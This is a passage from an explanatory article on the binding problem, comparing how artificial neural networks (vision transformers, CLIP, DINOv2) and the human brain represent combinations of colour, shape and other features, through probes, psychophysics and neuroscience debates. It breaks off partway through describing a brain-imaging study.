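# Features or wholes: how neural networks represent what they see and hear

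## What it means to perceive features or wholes

A picture of a red square beside a blue circle has four simple features: red, blue, square and circle. A picture of a blue square beside a red circle has the same four. A list of these features is not enough to tell the two pictures apart, because it leaves out which colour belongs to which shape. Representing which features belong together is called *binding*. How a brain or a machine does this is the binding problem, which psychologists and neuroscientists have debated for decades. A *bag of features* is a representation that records only which features are present, not how they combine or where they are. Artificial neural networks now do most automatic recognition of images and sounds, and researchers disagree about how far their internal representations go beyond a bag of features.

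*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between knowing the features and knowing the objects in a scene. Its *feature code* is a row of ones and zeros with one entry per feature, and an entry is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene. Its *object code* has one entry per possible object, where an object is a combination of features. Two colours and two shapes allow four objects: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. A picture of a red square and a blue circle therefore has the object code (1, 0, 0, 1), and a picture with the colours swapped has (0, 1, 1, 0), but both have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). The object code determines the feature code, but the feature code doesn't always determine the object code. Seven different sets of objects contain all four features (two pairs, four triples and the full set), so a perfect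 list of features still leaves about 2.8 bits of uncertainty about which objects are present if the seven sets are equally likely. This uncertainty grows steeply with the number of colours and shapes.

People occasionally report seeing one object's colour on another, an error called an *illusory conjunction*. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, make similar errors. Huang and colleagues reproduce a case from Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which a model described one cell of a grid puzzle as "a triangle with an X inside", mixing that cell with its neighbour. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters cut the grid into separate images, so they seem to have come more from failing to keep the cells apart than from failing to recognise the shapes.

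### Three questions that often run together

To ask whether a system perceives "features or wholes" is to ask at least three things.

A system may represent an object's attributes, such as its colour and shape, separately or in combination. In a *separable code*, red contributes the same thing to the code for a red square as to the code for a red circle. A *conjunctive code* instead has a pattern for red squares in particular.

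Perceiving a whole can also mean perceiving how its parts are arranged. Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* that four line segments can form a square or a cross. A list of the segments might not distinguish the two shapes. Processing is *configural* when it depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts themselves.

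The remaining question, *grouping*, is which regions of an image come from the same thing. Two overlapping deer have the same colour, texture and species, but a viewer still has to work out which leg belongs to which animal.

Assigning the right colour to the right shape differs from all of these, because a system could do it in several ways. It could keep a dedicated pattern for every combination, or group the regions first and then read colour and shape off each group. Huang and colleagues deliberately define binding without specifying the method. At the Vision Sciences Society's May 2026 symposium, *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that human vision uses more than one principle, and that attributing features to a common object is only one of them.

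A network can evidently recognise objects in ordinary photographs with rather little sensitivity to how their parts are arranged. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which the same sixteen square patches show, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. They compared two networks of the same basic design on this test and on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network that had learned from category labels scored 76.35% on ImageNet and 23.61% on the anagram pairs. SigLIP, which had learned from captioned images, scored 74.96% on ImageNet and 77.78% on the anagram pairs.

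One network can also be better than another at grouping patches into objects without being reliably better at assigning attributes to those objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested how well one can tell from a network's internal activity whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Accuracy was 90.2% for DINOv2-Large and 82.9% for a CLIP network of similar size, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Huang and colleagues measured how much a whole-image vector reveals about which colour goes with which shape, beyond what the features alone reveal. On pictures of simple coloured shapes, CLIP's vector revealed 47.7% of the available information and DINOv2-Large's revealed 41.8%, but DINOv2-Large led on one of two sets of natural photographs. The comparison between the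 two tests is loose, because one used pairs of patches and the other a single pooled vector.

JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu reported at the same symposium that regions of the human ventral pathway (the stream of visual areas most involved in recognition) encode both colour and form, but mostly not particular combinations of the two. In the artificial networks they examined, colour and form were coded increasingly in combination from layer to layer. People have little trouble seeing which of two shapes in plain view is red, so coding colour and form mostly separately in those brain regions does not prevent people from binding each colour to the right shape.

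### Gestalt wholes and Garner's dimensions

Many nineteenth-century psychologists held that a perception is a bundle of elementary sensations. As Green (1997) recounts in *Introduction to "Perception"*, melodies were hard to explain this way, because a tune moved to another key can consist of entirely different notes and remain the same tune. The Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels concluded that the listener hears the notes plus one further element, a "form-quality". Max Wertheimer, who founded the Gestalt school in the 1910s, thought instead that the listener hears the melody first, and that what each note sounds like already depends on the whole.

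Kurt Koffka, another founder of the school, wrote in 1935 that "the whole is something else than the sum of its parts", because he considered summing meaningless here. The popular slogan that the whole is *more* than the sum of its parts misstates this position. Some of the school's main evidence came from the Rubin vase, a figure that people see either as a vase or as two facing profiles. A list of sensations would be the same for both percepts, so it omits whatever makes them differ. The argument has the same form as the one about the red square, but here the missing information is which region counts as the object and which as background.

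Gestalt psychologists had trouble turning such demonstrations into measurements, and Wagemans and colleagues list vague definitions as one reason the school declined in the 1950s and 1960s. Later experimenters devised more precise tests. In 1977, James Pomerantz and colleagues asked people to find the odd diagonal line in a display. They then added an identical L-shaped corner to every line, which gave no information about the target and should have made the search harder. The corners turned the diagonals into triangles and arrows, and people found the odd one more than twice as fast. Shifting the same parts slightly removed the benefit.

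The American psychologist Wendell Garner developed a way to measure whether people perceive attributes separately. He used very small sets of stimuli, such as a red circle, a green circle, a red square and a green square, and tested how people's judgements of one dimension depend on the other. If people sort by colour as fast when shape varies at random as when it stays fixed, shape does not interfere with their judgements of colour. If the random variation slows them down, psychologists now call the effect Garner interference. He also tested whether people sort faster when colour and shape vary together, so that either one gives the answer.

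Colour and shape show neither effect, and Garner called such dimensions *separable*. Hue and brightness, or hue and saturation, of a single colour chip show both, and he called these *integral*. The two kinds also differ in how dissimilarities combine. If two stimuli differ by $a$ on one dimension and $b$ on the other, people judge separable stimuli to differ by about $a + b$, the sum of the two differences, and integral ones by about $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. Differences of 3 and 4 therefore combine to about 7 for separable stimuli and about 5 for integral ones.

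The distinction between integral and separable dimensions is not sharp. Blunden, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, note that Garner's tests do not always agree with one another, that many researchers place dimensions on a continuum, and that practice may make separable dimensions integral. In their experiments, sixteen people sorted blended faces that varied along two artificial dimensions. Some participants pooled the dimensions into a single process, and others handled them in parallel. Garner's terms describe the speed and pattern of people's judgements, so finding out whether the code inside a brain or a network is separable requires measuring the code itself.

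### How a network turns an image into vectors

A colour image reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Each layer produces a collection of *vectors*, which are ordered lists of numbers, and any claim about how a network represents a red square is a claim about these vectors.

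A *convolutional network* slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under a filter by the filter's weights and sums the results. A filter with positive weights on its left and negative ones on its right therefore yields a large number at an edge between light and dark. The results of all the filters at one position form the vector for that position. The next layer applies its own filters to these vectors, so each of its values depends on a somewhat larger area of the image. In a deep network, one late value may depend on most of the picture. Many such networks end by averaging the vectors over all positions and computing category scores from the resulting vector. BagNet is a convolutional network in which each value before the averaging depends on only a small area of the image. It cannot relate distant parts before the averaging,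 and it scores near chance on the anagram test of Doshi and colleagues.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced *vision transformers*, which start differently. The network cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a row of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels × 3 colour channels), uses learned weights to map the row to a vector, and adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a *patch token*, which each layer then updates in turn. Vision transformers have very little of the two-dimensional neighbourhood structure that is built into every layer of a convolutional network, and at the start of training even the position vectors carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

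The patches exchange information through *attention*. From each token $i$ the layer computes three vectors, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by multiplying them entry by entry and summing, and then turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

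Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then adds the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$'s existing vector. A patch on a deer's leg might therefore take in much from other patches of the same deer and little from the grass. A second step processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. Li and colleagues conclude that, since information can move between patches only through attention, any grouping of patches into objects has to arise through relations between tokens.

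Many vision transformers add a token that corresponds to no patch. This *summary token*, written [CLS] for "class", begins as the same learned vector for every image. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, it attends to all the patches, and the network then computes the image's label from it. The summary token is only as long as the token of a single patch. In DINOv2-Large, on images with eighteen coloured shapes each, Huang and colleagues recovered 48.5% of the information about which objects were present from the summary token and 92.2% from the full set of patch tokens in the last layer. A finding about a network can therefore depend on which vectors the researchers examined.

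### What training rewards

*Supervised* training shows the network images that people have labeled and adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts the wrong label. This reinforces whatever helps the network name the category, whether that is the layout of an animal's body or the texture of its fur.

*Self-supervised* training needs no labels because it derives its targets from the images themselves. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops and altered versions of the same image, while a masked autoencoder (MAE) is trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image.

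*Image-text* training, used for CLIP and SigLIP, turns pictures and their captions into vectors and rewards the network when a picture's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions.

Li and colleagues suggest that DINO favours grouping because different views of a picture contain the same objects, and that training on captions does so because a phrase such as "the red car" refers to all the patches of one object. This is their interpretation, and the networks also differ in their training images. But self-supervised training alone clearly does not ensure strong grouping. In the same-object test, DINOv2-Large reached 90.2%, while the masked autoencoder, which is also self-supervised, reached 76.3%, less than four points above the baseline.

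### Reading a network with a probe

These percentages come from *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on the vectors inside a finished network without changing the network's weights. They run the network on many images, record the vectors at some layer, and train the probe to predict a known fact about each image, such as whether it contains a red square. They then test the probe on new images. Huang and colleagues used test images whose sets of features and objects did not occur in the training images, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the training images.

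What a probe can detect depends on its form. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it tests whether two patches belong to the same object by scoring each patch and adding the scores. If patches of object A score $a$ and patches of object B score $b$, the same-object pairs total $2a$ and $2b$, and a mixed pair totals $a + b$. This is exactly halfway between the other two totals, so no threshold can separate the mixed pair from both same-object pairs. A *quadratic probe* uses products of pairs of numbers and can therefore respond to a match between the patches. An experimenter with only linear probes would have concluded that the summary token of DINOv2-Large holds hardly any binding information, because those probes recovered 14.3% of the information about objects, while quadratic probes recovered 44.9% and multi-layer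 networks 48.5%.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can extract, but Huang and colleagues caution that the network may not use it. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between pairs of patches. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that probes recognise two patches of one object as belonging together less often as the distance between them increases, down to a floor above zero. The decline appeared in both DINO and CLIP networks and with three families of probe. If the result holds up, a figure such as 90.2% is an average over near and far pairs, and grouping in these networks is a matter of degree.

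## How the brain joins features, and whether it needs to

Neuroscientists took up the binding problem after they found visual areas that each seemed to specialise in one kind of feature. Scholte and de Haan trace this history in *Beyond binding* (2025). In monkeys, many neurons in area MT (V5 in humans) respond to the direction of motion, and neurons in area V4 respond to colour. Brain scans suggested similar areas in people. Some patients also seemed to have lost their perception of a single kind of feature. After strokes on both sides of her brain, the patient L.M. had great trouble seeing motion, although early reports described her acuity and colour vision as intact. Another patient, M.S., lost his colour vision. By the late 1980s, an influential view was that the brain handles motion, shape and colour in separate maps. It would then need a way to match the entries in one map with those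 in another.

Adding separate neurons for position does not help. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed one of the first artificial neural networks, gave the classic illustration of the problem, and *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* extends it to six neurons, one for each of two colours (yellow and blue), two shapes (triangle and rectangle) and two positions (upper and lower). A yellow triangle above a blue rectangle makes all six neurons fire, but so do three other scenes, because the neurons do not record which colour or position goes with which shape.

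### Visual search, misreports and Balint's syndrome

*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation automatically and everywhere at once, but that a person has to attend to one place after another to join those features correctly into objects. If so, finding something by a single feature should take about as long in a crowded display as in a sparse one, while finding it by a combination of features should take longer with every item added.

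In their first experiment, six people searched displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters, in which the distractors were always green Xs and brown Ts. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so people could identify it only by the combination. In the other condition the target was any blue letter or any S, so people had to look for both a colour and a shape but did not need to combine them.

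When a blue letter or an S was present, each extra letter in the display added only 3.1 milliseconds to the search on average, but searches for the green T slowed steadily as the display grew. Someone who checks letters one by one must check all of them if there is no target, but will on average find a target about halfway through. Search times should therefore rise half as steeply when the target is present, and the measured ratio was 0.43. Treisman and Gelade estimated that people checked a letter about every 60 milliseconds, or roughly 30 milliseconds for each letter added to a display containing the target. General difficulty does not seem to explain this pattern, because when they made the targets easier or harder to tell from the distractors, the rate varied between 40 and 92 milliseconds per item but the two-to-one ratio remained.

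But people may check the letters in groups rather than one at a time. Pashler (1987) found that in smaller displays, search times rose at nearly the same rate as items were added, whether or not the target was present. He proposed that people move from one large clump of items to the next, searching all the items in a clump at once.

Practice also changes the result. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Peter Tse and colleagues reported that with training, people come to find combinations almost as if they popped out of the display. The benefit carried over to combinations people had not practised. Treisman and Gelade had considered whether long practice might create a dedicated detector for green Ts, but a detector for one combination would not explain this transfer.

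If attention joins features, people whose attention is elsewhere should sometimes join the wrong ones. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in 1982 by briefly showing people two digits with a few coloured letters between them. Their main task was to report the digits, and they then reported what they could of the letters. Roelfsema (2023), in *Solving the binding problem*, recounts that someone shown a blue T and a brown R might report a brown T. Simple misperception could account for some wrong combinations, because people also occasionally reported colours that were not in the display. But Quilty-Dunn, in *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, points out that errors recombining features from the display were more common. Later experiments found fewer such errors when people attended to the object's location.

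These illusory conjunctions could arise in memory rather than while people are looking at the display. Treisman and Gelade themselves thought that correctly joined features might separate and recombine in memory, and people in such experiments always give their reports after the display has gone.

Similar errors occur in Balint's syndrome, a rare disorder that usually follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Patients have trouble locating things and often see only one object at a time, a symptom called simultanagnosia. The linguists Yu and Lau note that patients with simultanagnosia also join features wrongly. This fits Treisman's theory, because parietal areas help people direct attention to places. But patients who cannot attend normally may also have lost much of their sense of where things are, so the disorder alone does not show which loss causes the errors.

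Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that the parietal lobes help join features. At the same Vision Sciences Society symposium, Ana Chica and colleagues reported that activity in occipital, parietal and frontal areas was more closely coupled when people joined a colour and a shape correctly than when they joined them wrongly. Seda Karakose-Akbiyik and Alfonso Caramazza described a patient, DH, with neglect, a disorder in which people fail to notice things on one side. DH can report the colour, orientation and location of shapes on the left half of objects without being aware of the shapes themselves.

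### Attention to a location

In feature integration theory, location connects the separate feature maps. Attention selects a place and joins the features mapped there into one object. The theory therefore implies that people can sometimes recognise a single feature without knowing where it is, but must locate a combination of features before they can identify it.

Some later experiments support a role for attention. In *Object-Feature Binding Survives Dynamic Shifts of Spatial Attention*, 48 people reproduced the colour, orientation and location of a target. When they had to split their attention between places, their reports of the different features were less closely related. But Rangelov and Zeki (2014), in *Non-binding relationship between visual features*, found that attention may not be enough. They briefly showed people single bars and asked for the colour or the orientation. If people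 had joined the two features, they should have tended to get both right or both wrong, but accuracy on one was independent of accuracy on the other. With no other object to confuse the bar with, people may have had no need to join its features.

Another problem for the theory is that people can attend to one of two objects that overlap in the same place. Selecting that location would select the features of both, so attention must follow something besides location. The theory also leaves open what neurons do when a person attends.

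### Synchronous firing

Christoph von der Malsburg and a colleague proposed in 1986 that the timing of neural firing could mark which features belong together. Neurons responding to one object would fire in step with each other and out of step with neurons responding to other objects. The brain could then keep several objects separate at once without needing new neurons for new combinations of features. The idea inspired many neural network models.

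Early support for the idea that the brain binds features through synchronised firing came from experiments on cats. In 1989, Wolf Singer and colleagues found that neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) synchronised more strongly when responding to one long bar than to two short ones. The neurons fired in a rhythm of roughly 30 to 80 cycles per second, called gamma. Roelfsema, a neuroscientist in Amsterdam, co-wrote some of the 1990s papers that supported the idea, but he now argues that synchrony has nothing to do with binding.

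One of his reasons is that gamma synchrony disappears between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, but the head and legs of a giraffe in a picture can activate neurons in human V1 that are centimetres apart. Synchrony between different brain areas is also weak.

A more direct test had monkeys mentally trace one curve while ignoring another, which required them to group the pieces of the target curve and keep them separate from the other curve. If synchrony joins features, neurons responding to the same curve should have synchronised more than neurons responding to different curves. But the correlations were around 0.01 in both cases, and one monkey showed no synchrony at all.

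Histed and Maunsell tested whether the brain uses synchrony at all. They used light to trigger activity in the V1 of mice, either in a 3-millisecond burst or spread over 100 milliseconds. Mice detected both equally well as long as the total number of impulses was the same. This result counts against the assumption that synchronised impulses have a stronger effect on the neurons that receive them. However, this stimulation does not drive neurons the way an image does, and the task did not involve binding features.

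Chica and colleagues recorded stronger slow brain rhythms, in the alpha and beta bands, when people joined features correctly. They connect these rhythms with processes such as preparing for the display and suppressing distractors, so the finding does not show that the brain uses rhythms to label objects.

### Enhanced firing rates

Roelfsema proposes that neurons responding to the attended object all fire faster. Activity first spreads from lower to higher visual areas, and each neuron responds to the features it is tuned to. Connections within areas, and feedback from higher areas to lower ones, then raise the firing rate of neurons that respond to the attended object. When a viewer attends to a zebra in a picture, the neurons for its stripes, outline and category all fire faster, wherever in the brain they are.

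This spread should take time, and recordings are consistent with this. When monkeys trace a curve, the extra activity in V1 appears first in neurons that respond to the start of the curve and later in those that respond to its far end. In people, Jeurissen and colleagues measured how long it took to judge whether two dots lay on the same drawn object. People responded more slowly when the dots were farther apart and when the path between them ran through narrow parts of the object. A model in which the grouping spreads in circular steps, each as wide as fits inside the object at that point, predicted the response times with a correlation of 0.76.

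The later activity also appears to be necessary. When Kirchberger and colleagues silenced V1 in mice just after the first wave of responses, the mice could still detect a striped patch on a plain grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured one.

The main weakness of this mechanism is that it can mark only one object at a time. If the neurons for a zebra and a giraffe were all enhanced together, the code would again be ambiguous. Roelfsema accepts this limit and cites experiments in which people traced several curves one after another. Firing rates also depend on factors such as contrast, so fast firing could mean either a high-contrast object or a selected one. He answers that the brain can compare the neurons that attention affects with those it hardly affects.

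Much of the evidence, though, concerns how the brain groups contours rather than how it attaches colour to shape. The link to binding comes from findings that attending to one feature of an object also raises the response to its other features.

### Neurons tuned to combinations

The brain could also do without marks by having a neuron for each combination. A neuron that responds only to red vertical lines signals that red and vertical go together, and it does so in the first sweep of activity. This would explain why people recognise familiar combinations quickly.

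The number of detectors this solution requires grows steeply as objects vary in more ways. For ten colours, ten shapes, ten textures and ten directions of motion, coding each feature separately takes 40 kinds of detector, while coding every combination takes 10,000. If the brain needed a full set at each of a thousand positions, the totals would be 40,000 and ten million, and real objects vary in far more than four ways. Yu and Lau add that people readily bind combinations they have never seen and see two nearly identical objects as two. A detector for red squares would not by itself show how many red squares there are.

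Some neurons are tuned to more than one feature. Garg and colleagues (2019) measured the responses of individual V1 cells in monkeys. According to Quilty-Dunn's summary, most of the cells strongly selective for colour were also strongly selective for orientation, and nearly half of those selective for orientation were also selective for colour. The brain may therefore keep dedicated neurons for some combinations of features and use a slower, flexible process for the rest. Roelfsema takes this position and calls the combinations with dedicated neurons "base groupings".

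### Is the problem an artefact?

If neurons code features jointly from the start, the brain may not need to bind them later. The psychologist Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that the binding problem is ill-posed because it assumes that features are coded separately. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, replied that the brain might not have a separate map for every feature, but researchers would still have to explain why people know little about which features go with which objects when they aren't paying attention to them.

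Scholte and de Haan revived the charge in 2025 with more evidence. They argue that researchers found specialised areas partly because they looked for one expected property at a time. When experimenters showed ferrets lines that varied in orientation, length, direction and speed together, different combinations of these features activated the same groups of neurons. The famous patients' impairments were also less selective than textbooks suggest. L.M. could detect slow motion and recognise moving people, but had trouble with some static shapes. M.S. had trouble recognising objects and faces as well as colours.

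Their own group tested over 300 stroke patients on eight features, including colour, shape, motion and texture. They report no consistent link between a deficit in any one feature and damage to a particular area, including between colour deficits and V4 or motion deficits and MT. The method was sensitive enough to detect the known link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions of the visual field.

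Arnold (2026), in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, disputes this reading of the stroke data. He points out that the same study linked selective motion deficits to damage in two areas, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the study didn't find the links expected under the classical picture, from colour to V4 and from motion to MT. But the broader claim that no deficit goes with damage to any particular area seems too strong.

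Scholte and de Haan also offer an explanation for illusory conjunctions. In nature, features occur together in predictable ways, as certain colours and textures do in fruit and leaves. The brain may have learned these patterns and so may seldom need to combine isolated features. Experiments that briefly show arbitrarily coloured letters remove the patterns and so create the problem they are meant to reveal. Treisman and Gelade had already allowed for part of this in 1980, when they remarked that people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even if their attention is elsewhere.

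Arnold's best counterexample does not depend on a brief glimpse. In one display, red dots drift one way and green dots the other in the centre of the screen, while the directions are reversed in the periphery. People who look steadily at the centre often see all the red dots moving the same way, so they see the peripheral dots moving in the wrong direction. In another display, the colour changes halfway through each period of rotation, so each colour appears equally with both directions. People still see the display turning mostly clockwise while it is green. These displays are as artificial as coloured letters, but they show that people can continue to combine features wrongly even when they have time to look.

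Scholte and de Haan also cite deep networks, which they say recognise objects without separating features and so have nothing to rejoin. This is a weak argument, because a network can usually name the main object in a photograph without matching colours to objects. When a task does require that matching, networks make errors. Roelfsema asked the image generator DALL·E 2 for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe, and it produced a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

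Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han told the Vision Sciences Society symposium that networks with separate pathways for identity and location learned faster and were more accurate than networks with a single pathway, and that the advantage grew with the number of objects. Arnold doubts that such networks reveal much about human vision, because they do not face the same constraints as brains.

In March 2026, the journal that had published the original article printed a reply by Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre, *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), and a response from Scholte and de Haan, *Beyond binding* (2026). According to Scholte and de Haan, the reply holds that the brain generally has to bind features across segregated maps to see coherent objects. They answer that there is "specialization without segregation". In their view, an area such as V4 responds especially strongly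 to colour but also carries information about shape and position. Damage to V4 can impair colour vision, but this doesn't show that colour is stored only there. They predict that dense sampling of responses to natural images will show gradual changes across the cortex, with no sharp borders between features.

Both sides now agree that the brain must bind features explicitly when natural regularities fail, for instance when objects are camouflaged, cluttered or partly hidden, or when people must judge a relation such as whose hand is in view. They also agree that attention, grouping and feedback within the visual system do this binding. They still disagree about ordinary viewing. Scholte and de Haan think that most combinations of features can be read directly from the first sweep of activity, and that attention only sharpens what is already there.

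Overlap between features does not guarantee this. Suppose each neuron responds to both colour and shape, but its response is simply an amount $c$ for the colour plus an amount $s$ for the shape. Suppose also that its responses to two objects add up. A red square and a blue circle then produce

$$c(\text{red}) + s(\text{square}) + c(\text{blue}) + s(\text{circle}),$$

and a blue square and a red circle produce the same total. Every neuron is sensitive to both features, yet no neuron distinguishes the two scenes. To tell them apart, the brain needs either neurons whose response to a combination differs from the sum or neurons that respond to only one of the objects because of where it is. The question matters in practice, since the human visual areas that Taylor and Xu examined mostly lacked codes for particular combinations.

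### More than one kind of binding

In his symposium talk, *Two ways to see a red square*, Quilty-Dunn argued that the visual system represents the same combination of features more than once, for different purposes. One kind of binding attributes the features to a single object, much as the sentence "that thing is red and square" does, and is useful for systems outside vision, including those that produce speech. Other kinds serve processes within vision, such as estimating the average size of many circles at a glance.

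His earlier chapter gives the evidence in more detail. If attention were necessary for all binding, combinations that people ignore should have no effect on them. Mordkoff and Halterman (2008) tested this by surrounding a coloured target shape with other coloured shapes, called flankers. People pressed a left or right button depending on the target and had no instructions about the flankers. Unknown to them, some flanker combinations usually appeared when one particular button was correct, such as a yellow diamond with the left button. Neither colour nor shape alone predicted the button. People still responded faster when the flankers matched the correct button, so they must have picked up the combinations.

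The effect remained when the flankers were farther from the target, with other shapes in between. In a standard version of the task, where each flanker combination had its own button, the combinations had no effect. Quilty-Dunn concludes that the visual system binds some features without attention, but that people need attention to use a combination in a deliberate response. The argument assumes that people did not attend to the flankers. The experimenters made such attention unlikely but could not rule it out.

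He suggests that this kind of binding works as it does in a photograph. A sentence has separate words for an object's colour and shape, so one can delete either, but a point in a colour photograph has no separate parts for its attributes. One can describe its hue, brightness, saturation and two coordinates of position as a single point in five-dimensional space. These features are bound because they are all values of the same point, and nothing separate represents an object they belong to.

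This works well for colour and position, but a single point has no shape. To represent a red square, the visual system also has to register that the red points together fill a square region. Quilty-Dunn uses points only as a simplification, and the parts of such a representation could be larger. But if the parts are smaller than the objects, the visual system still has to work out which parts belong together before it can assign a shape to any object.

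## Separate and joint codes for an object's attributes

Whether a code records which colour goes with which shape depends on how it combines the two, as a small example shows. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and likewise let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The simplest way to code an object is to write its colour and then its shape, which makes a red square (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1, 0, 1). Suppose the code for a scene is the sum of the codes for its objects. A red square with a blue circle then gives

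$$(1,0,1,0)+(0,1,0,1)=(1,1,1,1),$$

and a red circle with a blue square gives

$$(1,0,0,1)+(0,1,1,0)=(1,1,1,1).$$

Nothing that reads only this vector can tell the two scenes apart, however powerful it is.

Multiplying the two attributes avoids the collision. The *outer product* of a colour vector and a shape vector is a table with one row per colour entry and one column per shape entry, and each cell holds the product of the two. The table for a red square has a 1 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere. Adding the tables for the objects in each scene gives

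$$\text{red square, blue circle}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{red circle, blue square}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The tables differ, and multiplying either one by the vector for square gives the square's color. The first table gives (1, 0), which is red, and the second gives (0, 1), which is blue. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed such codes in 1990 and called them *tensor products*. Huang and colleagues list them among the ways a network might encode objects.

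For eight colours and eight shapes, the separable code writes the attributes side by side and takes 8 + 8 = 16 numbers, while the table takes 8 × 8 = 64. For $k$ attributes with $n$ values each, the totals are $nk$ and $n^k$. The rapid growth of $n^k$ is also the problem with having a dedicated neuron for every combination. But a network can tell the two scenes apart without the whole table. If red and square are +1 and blue and circle are −1, it could add one number to the separable code, the product of colour and shape. This product is +1 for a red square or a blue circle and −1 for a red circle or a blue square, so it totals 2 in one scene and −2 in the other. With more colours and shapes, one such number is no longer enough, but a joint code can still be much shorter than the full table.

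For a picture of a single object, the collision never arises. The vector (1, 0, 1, 0) can only mean a red square.

A network can also represent several objects without mixing up their attributes, as long as it keeps the objects in separate vectors. If one position holds (1, 0, 1, 0) and another holds (0, 1, 0, 1), the colours and shapes remain paired. The pairing is lost only when the network adds the positions together, as many convolutional networks do in an averaging step at the end. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that the patch tokens of a vision transformer retain far more information about which objects are present than its single summary token does. Location seems to be a particularly good way to keep objects separate. In simulations that Sereno and Han described to the Vision Sciences Society, networks could use a map of identity, luminance, orientation or location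 to constrain binding, and the location map was always the best choice when the attributes varied independently.

Single features are also easy to read from the table. Adding up its top row gives the number of red objects, and adding up its left column gives the number of squares. A linear probe can compute both because they are weighted sums. If one linear probe for colour and another for shape both succeed, the experimenter therefore still doesn't know whether the code is separable.

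### Measuring the interaction

To find out, one has to compare the responses to whole combinations. Show a network every colour in every shape, one object at a time, and call its vector of activations for colour $c$ and shape $s$ $h(c,s)$. Any such set of vectors can be written as

$$h(c,s)=m+a(c)+b(s)+g(c,s).$$

Here $m$ is the average over all the objects. The colour term $a(c)$ is the average over all objects of that colour, minus $m$, and the shape term $b(s)$ is defined the same way for shape. Whatever remains is the *interaction* $g(c,s)$, which is zero in a separable code.

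When the codes of two objects add, the interaction is also the only thing that can separate the swapped scenes. The mean, colour and shape terms are the same in both totals and cancel, which leaves a difference of

$$g(\text{red, square})+g(\text{blue, circle})-g(\text{red, circle})-g(\text{blue, square}).$$

A natural measure is the share of the variance that the interaction accounts for:

$$\frac{\sum_{c,s}\lVert g(c,s)\rVert^2}{\sum_{c,s}\lVert h(c,s)-m\rVert^2}.$$

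It is 0 for the code that writes colour and shape side by side. For the outer-product code with two colours and two shapes, it is only one third, because the table cells for red squares and red circles together still form a pattern for red. With eight colours and eight shapes, it is seven ninths. The same value can therefore come from a fully conjunctive code in a small experiment and a much weaker interaction in a large one. Random variation between measurements also ends up in $g$ unless the experimenters repeat each combination or test on fresh data. A small share may still be enough for binding if the interaction is consistent and later processing can read it.

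A related test is to train a linear probe to tell red from blue on some shapes and then try it on others. In a separable code, changing the colour shifts the activations by the same amount whatever the shape, so the probe should work equally well on the new shapes. In the outer-product code, a probe trained on red and blue squares puts weight only on the two cells for squares. Both cells are zero for any circle, so the probe's accuracy on circles is no better than chance. A linear probe trained on circles as well would read colour perfectly.

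A clear drop in the probe's accuracy on new shapes is thus evidence of an interaction between color and shape, but high accuracy is weaker evidence that there is none. Suppose red and blue squares lie 13 units apart along the direction the probe uses, and red and blue circles lie only 7 units apart. The code has an interaction because the distance between the colors depends on the shape, but the circles may still fall on the correct sides of the probe's boundary.

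### Colour and form in the human visual pathway

Taylor and Xu (2022), in *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, applied these ideas to brain scans. In one experiment, 12 people looked at red or green spirals that turned clockwise or counterclockwise. In the other, 13 people, including four from the first experiment, looked at red or green patterns made of curvy or spiky shapes. For each visual region, Taylor and Xu trained linear classifiers on the activity of the 300 most active voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures.

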